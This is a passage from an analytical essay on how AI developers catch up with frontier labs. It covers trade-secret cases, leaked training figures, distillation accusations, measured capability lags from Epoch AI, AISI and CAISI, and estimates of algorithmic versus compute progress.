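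By then, xAI's argument depended on a single presentation. xAI alleged that Xuechen Li, a former engineer, had described the company's reinforcement-learning methods for the model Grok 4 while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, the argument failed because Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that Li was revealing trade secrets. She also held that a company does not unlawfully acquire a secret by passively listening to a candidate who volunteers it, although the candidate may still be liable.

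Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that in July xAI gave notice of an appeal and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs. Apple sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that a former engineer had kept an Apple laptop and used it to download dozens of confidential files after he left.

Prosecutors have had more success when somebody copied files. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began uploading confidential documents to his personal account in May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, they covered Google's chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Scaling papers usually leave out this kind of engineering knowledge. Ding later founded a company in China, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which the company said of Google's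 computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He received a sentence of one day less than a year for the thefts and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Prosecutors argued that the files could have given Ding's companies an unfair advantage, but this doesn't show that anyone trained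 a better model with them.

Engineers who change employer can use what they remember without leaving the records that files leave, which a court can examine. For example, an engineer who remembers that a certain learning rate made a training run collapse can avoid the same mistake in a new job without mentioning it to anyone.

### Leaked training details

Cottier left leaks out of his case studies, but in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* he suspected that researchers at different laboratories sometimes shared information informally. One journalist seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it.

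Leaks became more important once companies stopped publishing figures. In May 2023, six days after Google announced PaLM 2, CNBC reported from internal documents that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google did not confirm this, but the figures fit its public statement that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM and used more compute. Training at that scale would have taken about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times PaLM's total. The leaked figures also give 10.6 tokens per parameter, about halfway between PaLM's 1.4 and the 20 used for DeepMind's Chinchilla. A rival could take this as a sign that the Chinchilla result was influencing Google's products.

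The newsletter SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account of GPT-4 in July 2023:

- a mixture of 16 experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, some 280 billion of them active for each token
- 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeated text
- about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months
- about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of $63 million.

The figures are consistent with one another, since six operations per active parameter per token give 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but anyone inventing them could have done the same calculation. A few weeks earlier, the programmer George Hotz had described GPT-4 as eight models with 220 billion parameters each. His description gives nearly the same total number of parameters with half as many experts, and both accounts may have come from the same source. In 2024 Nvidia used a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example in a presentation,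 which many people took as confirmation. OpenAI has never confirmed the figures.

If the report about GPT-4 was right, a competitor learned from it that OpenAI had chosen a mixture of experts and used almost 70 times GPT-3's compute. This would help the competitor decide how many chips to buy, but it would help much less with training, because the report lacked the tested settings that OpenAI had published for GPT-3. The competitor also had to decide whether to risk millions of dollars on an anonymous source.

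Leaked parameters are easier to check, since anyone can run the model. Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly. People who could not have afforded to train LLaMA could then use and adapt it, but they gained no experience of training such a model from scratch.

### Copying a rival's answers

A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

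Anthropic based these attributions on its own account records, which outsiders can't inspect. Critics, including Musk, replied that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's writing without permission. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it does not rebut the accusation. Judging by the numbers, the three companies probably did not benefit equally. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples in a single round of fine-tuning for R1, more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to it.

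Distillation transfers behaviour from one model to another. A model trained on answers that show good reasoning or programming can improve at those skills, and its developer spends less on finding or writing examples. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers, which could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. But a developer can't learn from another model's answers how large a model to build, how many tokens to train it on or how to keep thousands of chips working. The developer also still needs a good base model, so distillation is most useful late in training and can't replace a scaling law.

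### Comparing the routes

| Route | When a rival can use it | What it can convey | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | On publication, often months after the work | Evidence that scale works, a budget rule, some settings | Anyone with enough compute and skill |
| Researcher who changes employer | Within days in California, up to a year later in Britain | Judgement, debugging skill and memory of failures | Companies that can attract and equip the researcher |
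| Leaked figures | From days to months after a model's release | Size, data and compute, often unconfirmed | Anyone willing to trust the source |
| Stolen files | While the employee still works for the owner | Complete designs or code | People willing to break the law, with similar hardware |
| Copied outputs | As soon as a model is on sale | Behaviour | Developers with a good base model |
| Independent rediscovery | Unpredictable | Whatever the second group tests | Groups that can afford the experiments |

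A researcher who changes employer can convey more than a paper and answer questions when something goes wrong. But each researcher can work for only a few employers, while every developer can read a paper the day it is published. BigScience hired no one from DeepMind, yet learned of the Chinchilla result in time to use it. Mistral's founders did not have to wait for papers, but few groups could have assembled that team or raised the money to pay it.

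Secrecy therefore affects some followers more than others. When a leading laboratory stops publishing, Meta can still offer that laboratory's researchers higher pay and large numbers of chips. A university or a small company can rarely offer either, so it has to rely on rumours, open-weight models and the papers that other developers still publish.

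## How far followers have lagged, 2020–2026

If followers had relied mainly on the leaders' papers, they should have fallen further behind once the leaders published less. A rough way to check this is to measure the capability lag, which is the number of months between a leader reaching some level of performance and the first follower reaching it. The same models can give quite different lags depending on how the lag is measured.

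### Three ways to count one lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The lag behind GPT-5 was therefore 256 days, or 8.4 months.

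However, the scores are estimates. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2 in January 2026, with a margin of error from 145.1 to 154.6. GPT-5's margin runs from 146.4 to 157.6. The ranges overlap so much that one could reasonably call the models equal, which would cut the lag to 5.7 months.

Another way to measure the lag is to count how long before a follower's release the leaders passed its score. They passed K2.6's 151.6 points on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 points), five months before K2.6 came out. This lag is much shorter than 8.4 months because the leaders had hardly improved between August and November.

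### Epoch's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score that both groups had reached, it measured how much later the open models got there, counting an open model as level if the difference was not statistically significant. Individual lags ranged widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 was roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after Anthropic released it.

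Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different method. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and treated the leading model's advantage as not significant if the open-weight model won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

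Epoch describes the four-month lag as slightly longer than the earlier one, but the evidence for an increase is weak. Four months is well inside the earlier margin of error, and the two estimates used different methods. The October method excluded any score that no open-weight model had yet reached, so a large jump by a leader didn't count until a follower caught up. The newer method counts the jump from the day it happens.

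The difference in scores suggests that four months is a low estimate of the lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in early 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress. A range of four to seven months is therefore a safer estimate.

Epoch AI also compares countries. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This lag is longer than the one between open and closed models, partly because the two comparisons include different followers. Llama 3.1 counts as a follower among open models, but it is American, so it does not shorten China's lag.

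### Government tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can hack into computer systems since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in this skill, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

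The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

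The 4-to-7-month range applies to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. But on a simulated corporate network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model in this field, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI reported that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

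p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 per cent.

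Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, as it had in AISI's short tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a lag in months. On a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven.

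In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up only with models from before those jumps, so the short lags measured in July may not last.

### Why the figures differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the test used, as GLM-5.2 shows. The shortest lag in the table below comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page that uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

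| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months. But on CAISI's own unpublished programming test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

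Developers can raise a model's scores on well-known tests more than its general ability, either deliberately or by training on similar questions. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers may work harder to improve public scores. CAISI's results for V4-Pro fit this explanation. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model scored about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

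| Test | Available to the public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school mathematics contest | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | Yes | 46% | 32% (estimate) |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | Mostly not | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 60% | 44% |

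V4-Pro was ahead or close behind on the two best-known academic tests and 16 or 17 points behind on the two that developers can't easily see. Tuning for public tests can't fully explain the difference, because V4-Pro was also well behind on the public hacking puzzles. The model may be weaker at some kinds of work. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

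How an evaluator runs a model also affects its scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Zhipu for the mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, where a faulty set-up would have made them look worse than they are, so it first reproduced some of the developers' published results.

All these lags are measured between release dates. As Epoch AI points out, leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the real lags may be longer. OpenAI probably held GPT-3 back for seven months, which is as long as most of the lags measured in 2026. Followers can also hold models back, but they have more reason to release a good model quickly.

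### Before and after four publications

If the main scaling publications had helped followers catch up, lags should have shortened after each one. The table compares the nearest measurable cases. Epoch's averages begin in January 2023, so the figures for GPT-3 and its rivals come from Cottier's case studies.

| Publication | Lag before | Lag after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | No comparable figure | 7 months to Gopher, 23 months to OPT-175B |
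| Chinchilla paper, March 2022 | 23 months, GPT-3 to OPT-175B | 14 months, GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2 |
| o1 announcement, September 2024 | 1 month, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 | 4 months, o1-mini to DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 report, December 2024 | 1 month, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 | 6 to 8 months, GPT-5 to Kimi K2.5 or K2.6 |

The lag shortened after DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper. DeepSeek had repeated the paper's experiment before it built V2, so the paper may have contributed. But the comparison uses only one pair of models from before the paper and one from after, and Meta had started late on OPT-175B, which may have lengthened the earlier lag.

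The lag grew after o1. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 points in September 2024, far above Llama 3.1's 128, and open-weight models had to catch up again. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 the following January, matching o1 on the AIME mathematics exam but not on Epoch's broader index, where the full version of o1 scored 142.7. DeepSeek reached that level only in May 2025, more than eight months after OpenAI announced o1, when a revised R1 scored 142.2. The four scores for reasoning models come from three editions of the index, so differences of half a point are not meaningful.

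The gap shows no sign of a lasting fall after DeepSeek-V3 either. V3 was nearly 10 points behind o1 at release, and the average gap in early 2026 was 8 points. The exception is AISI's hacking tests, where the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. By then, developers had been able to study DeepSeek's methods for more than a year, but AISI's newer range is based on only two models and one kind of skill.

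Four events are too few to show that publication affected the lag. If publication made no difference and the lag were equally likely to rise or fall after each event, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance (about 6 per cent) of it falling after all four, so even four falls would not pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. The lag actually fell once and rose twice, and the remaining case has nothing to compare it with. OpenAI announced o1 only 15 weeks before DeepSeek released V3, so nobody can separate the effects of those two events.

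The measurements are also too imprecise to detect whether a paper helped followers catch up by a month or two, though a gain of that size would be valuable to them. Epoch's first average draws on almost three years of data, but its 90 per cent interval is still four months wide.

Lags also depend on how quickly the leaders improve. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score rose by only four points, which made it easier for Meta to catch up in July. Progress was much faster from o1 onward. Three of the four publications in the table announced or explained a leader's advance, so followers learned from the same advances that raised the score they had to match.

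### Did secrecy widen the gap?

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods in March 2023, and Google also began to hold back its papers that year. This secrecy allows a rough test of how much followers relied on the leaders' papers. If followers had depended mainly on them, their lag should have grown, perhaps by about the six months that Cottier estimated for rediscovering GPT-3.

The first result after the change fits that prediction. Open-weight developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4, far longer than Epoch's average lag for the whole period. But by July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI began withholding its methods, they had almost caught up with the leaders. In early 2026 they were four to seven months behind. AISI, using other organisations' data, also found that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

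Followers had to speed up to stay that close. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year with ordinary models and by 14 with reasoning models. A follower that stayed four months behind in 2026 was therefore improving more than twice as fast as it would have at the earlier pace. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that K3 is about six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, but adds that more now happens in each month.

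The best-funded followers therefore seem to have been able to stay within several months of the leaders without new papers from them. This is evidence against the strongest claim about how much publication helped, that followers would have been stuck without it. It is only weak evidence that the papers had little effect, because nobody knows what the lag would have been if OpenAI and Google had kept publishing. The lag might have been close to zero, in which case secrecy gained the two companies four to seven months.

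Followers could also have learned what the leaders no longer published from former employees, leaks and copied outputs. Chinese companies began to publish more just as the leaders published less. Followers also had growing amounts of compute, which could have made up for some missing knowledge.

The secrecy was also incomplete, since OpenAI's o1 announcement showed competitors which approach to pursue. Older papers remained available, and some took years to have their full effect, as Google's work on mixtures of experts did at DeepSeek. Developers in 2026 may therefore still have been relying on research published before the change. If so, the effects of secrecy on the lag would appear only later.

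These measurements follow the best open-weight or Chinese model at any given time, which usually comes from one of a few well-funded companies with experienced staff. A university or small company that relied on published methods could have fallen much further behind after 2023 without changing the figures.

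## How much catching up is owed to published knowledge

A follower can stay within a few months of the leaders by learning better methods, buying more compute, or both, and the length of its lag does not show which. Only some of the methods come from published papers. Several studies have tried to separate the effects of methods and compute, and their results allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

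### Two budgets and one improvement

Pilz and colleagues write a developer's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money the developer spends on training. The function f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations produce. A paper can improve f_a for everyone who reads it. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and AI chips have roughly doubled in performance per dollar every two years, so a follower makes some progress without reading anything.

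Suppose the leader spends $100 million on training, the follower spends $10 million, and somebody finds a method that makes each training operation three times as effective. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching the leader's old level of performance from $100 million to about $33 million, and the performance effect gives each developer three times as much effective computation for the same budget.

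The table below adds test scores, with the leader starting at an assumed 50 per cent. The link between compute and scores comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 models.

| | Leader's budget, in old-method dollars | Follower's budget, in old-method dollars | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
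| Before the method | $100 million | $10 million | 50% | 31% |
| Both have the method | $300 million | $30 million | 59% | 40% |
| Only the leader has it | $300 million | $10 million | 59% | 31% |

If the leader keeps the method private, the gap is 28 points. Publishing the method narrows the gap to about 20, roughly what it was before anyone had the method.

The follower also still falls short of the leader's original level. If a threefold gain arrived every year and the follower's budget never grew, it would reach that level after

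log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

When scores are close to the maximum, the same method would narrow the gap even if both developers used it. A leader that started at 95 per cent would be 5.4 points ahead before using the method and 3.9 points ahead afterwards, because it has little room left to improve.

Pilz and colleagues expect real gaps to be wider than this simple model suggests. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others. They also employ many of the researchers who find new methods, and can keep those methods secret.

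### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues collected models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They fitted the equation

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The period effect measures how much better models became on average at the same compute, and the developer effect measures how much better or worse one company's models score than others'. Raising 10 to the power of an effect divided by 0.79 converts the effect into a multiple of compute. The period effect between the first year of the sample and its last nine months is 0.69, so a developer in the later period needed about 7.5 times less compute for the same score.

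The next table applies the equation to two comparisons, one between the best models at the start and end of the sample and the other between small models that score just over 15 per cent. The figures are changes in log-odds, and the totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
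| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in compute was more than enough to explain all the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute. By contrast, more compute does not explain the improvement in small models. Nvidia's scored slightly higher than Google's with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and Nvidia's own techniques contributed about equally to that reduction in compute. A follower with little compute can therefore match an old model, but is unlikely to match a new one.

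The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The study uses an outsider's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, puts it at about 2 × 10²⁶. Using the commenter's figure in the same equation reduces the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.9, which is still by far the largest. Compute also remained the main source of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues left out every model whose figures came from that outsider.

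The estimate of shared progress is less stable. The study's coefficients imply a 2.2-fold gain for the 122 models from ten major developers, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. They imply a 51-fold gain for the larger half of those models. The 809 entries also represent far fewer independent training runs, since 770 of them derive from 211 base models.

Even a precise estimate of the period effect could not show whether papers narrow the gap between developers. The effect is the same for every developer, so it cancels out in a comparison of two models released at the same time. Papers might still help weaker developers become as efficient as stronger ones, but the equation can't be used to detect this because it includes only a single effect for each developer over the whole period.

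The equation also measures how efficient models became, but not how developers learned to improve them. Shared progress includes whatever spread through leaks, new employees, open-weight models and copied outputs, as well as better training text. A published method that only one company uses raises that company's developer effect instead. DeepSeek, which has published its methods in unusual detail, has the smallest effect of the ten, at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers, while Microsoft's is about 60 times. These figures are a poor guide to which company has the best engineering, because they leave out the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs a small model learned from. Efficiency varies by a factor of 41 even among models from the same company.

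### Published methods and scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* covers a longer period, from 2012 to 2023, using the results of 231 models on Wikipedia articles and a standard newspaper collection. It extends Hoffmann's loss formula so that each parameter and token counts for more every year. It estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates: Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold yearly gain calculated from the prices of open-weight models.

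Extended over nine years, the eight-month rate gives a 22,000-fold gain, while the compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold. The study attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 per cent to better methods, though it can't separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text.

The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, so it can't show whether papers narrowed or widened the gap between them. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) notes that the firms with the most text may also have the best methods, which would distort the estimate. A comparison with experiments that held the methods fixed suggests that the estimated rate is about nine times too high, in which case the halving time would be six years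 instead of eight months.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold total from individual methods, and could account for a factor of 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the last column shows each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | 16% |
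| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

This is good evidence that public research supplied most of the explained gain, because the transformer and the Chinchilla rule both came from freely available papers. It is weaker evidence about catching up, because every company that tried to match GPT-3 already used transformers. The transformer, the largest item in the table, therefore gave none of them an advantage over the others.

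The two main changes also gain value with scale, so publishing them helped large developers more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at budgets of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods raised efficiency only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that cheaper hardware would bring over ten years. In the example with two budgets, if the new method had made the leader four times as efficient and the follower three times, the leader's advantage in effective compute would have grown from 10 times to 13. Of these studies, the one by Gundlach and colleagues gives the clearest reason to think that papers can widen a gap, although it extrapolates from very small models.

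Small improvements also added up to less than their separate effects implied. Multiplying the individual gains from the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together produced only 7.9-fold. A follower that adopts ten published improvements should therefore expect a smaller gain than the ten reported gains multiplied together.

Some apparent progress in methods comes from growth in compute. A modern mixture of experts appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because compute budgets grow, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A follower that was only buying more chips could therefore seem to be learning quickly if its progress were measured against an LSTM.

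### Why catching up is faster than leading

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the governance team at the research institute MIRI, distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the increase in the best achievable performance that comes from better methods. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls after someone first reaches it.

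Scher measured catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025 by setting thresholds at every five points on the Artificial Analysis index. For each threshold, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average, using Scher's subjective weights, was 57-fold. Taking other studies into account, Scher estimated a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

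Two Alibaba models are an example of such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth as much training compute as Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier, but performed better.

The rates for individual thresholds ranged from 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year. The highest rate came from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, but training methods had not improved that much in a week. One commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which many people believe made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, were largely responsible for the result. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44 times and left the median at 16. The commenter accepted this, agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress,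 and forecast a fall of about 13 times at one threshold over the following year, compared with Scher's forecast of 20.

Other estimates are lower. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a common scale and compared their scores with their training compute. Their main method found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell about 6-fold a year. When they measured catch-up progress directly, much as Scher did, the median was about 10-fold a year, but they considered that method unreliable. The table shows how long it would take at each rate for the compute needed to fall to a tenth.

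| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57 times | 7 months |

Followers in 2026 were about four to seven months behind. A follower that matched a model after seven months would have needed more than half the leader's compute if compute requirements fell at the slowest rate, and less than a tenth if they fell at the fastest.

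Catch-up progress might be faster for several reasons. A follower can train on the outputs of an existing model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute. A follower also knows that the result is possible and may know how the leader achieved it. The leader may have to spend heavily for each further improvement.

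The measurement methods also differ. MIRI's figures include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the slowest estimate leaves out, but exclude the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions. Tuning for well-known benchmarks may have inflated the later scores.

Training on a stronger model's outputs has a large access effect but does little for the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. In the example with two budgets, it might make the follower's $10 million worth $30 million and leave the leader's at $100 million. MIRI's result is therefore the best evidence here for a narrowing gap, but papers are only one possible cause. It is also unclear how much this kind of training contributes. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their main analysis, and MIRI notes that their results were similar with those models included.

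Epoch AI argues in an essay that much of the measured progress in training efficiency comes from better data. Its best guess is that training overall becomes ten times as efficient each year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain a gap that large. If better data explains much of the progress, published papers probably explain less of it, because even DeepSeek has published little about its training text.

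### Dividing the credit

Followers also have more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1 times a year. If a follower's budget grows at that rate and its efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the share of its progress that comes from efficiency is

log(g) / (log(g) + log(4.1)).

If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year, it accounts for 42 per cent of the follower's progress, and compute accounts for the rest. With Scher's figure of 20, efficiency accounts for 68 per cent. In the small-model comparison by Mertens and colleagues, about half of the efficiency gain was progress shared by all developers. If the same was true of followers in general, shared knowledge accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of their progress.

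That figure could overstate what papers contributed, because shared progress also spread by other routes. It could also understate their contribution, because published methods that only some developers adopted don't count as shared, and when a company buys more chips because of a paper, the effect is recorded as compute. This second omission matters most for GPT-3, which by Cottier's account helped convince DeepMind and Google to use hardware they already had on large language models. A calculation like this one would attribute the models they then built almost entirely to compute.
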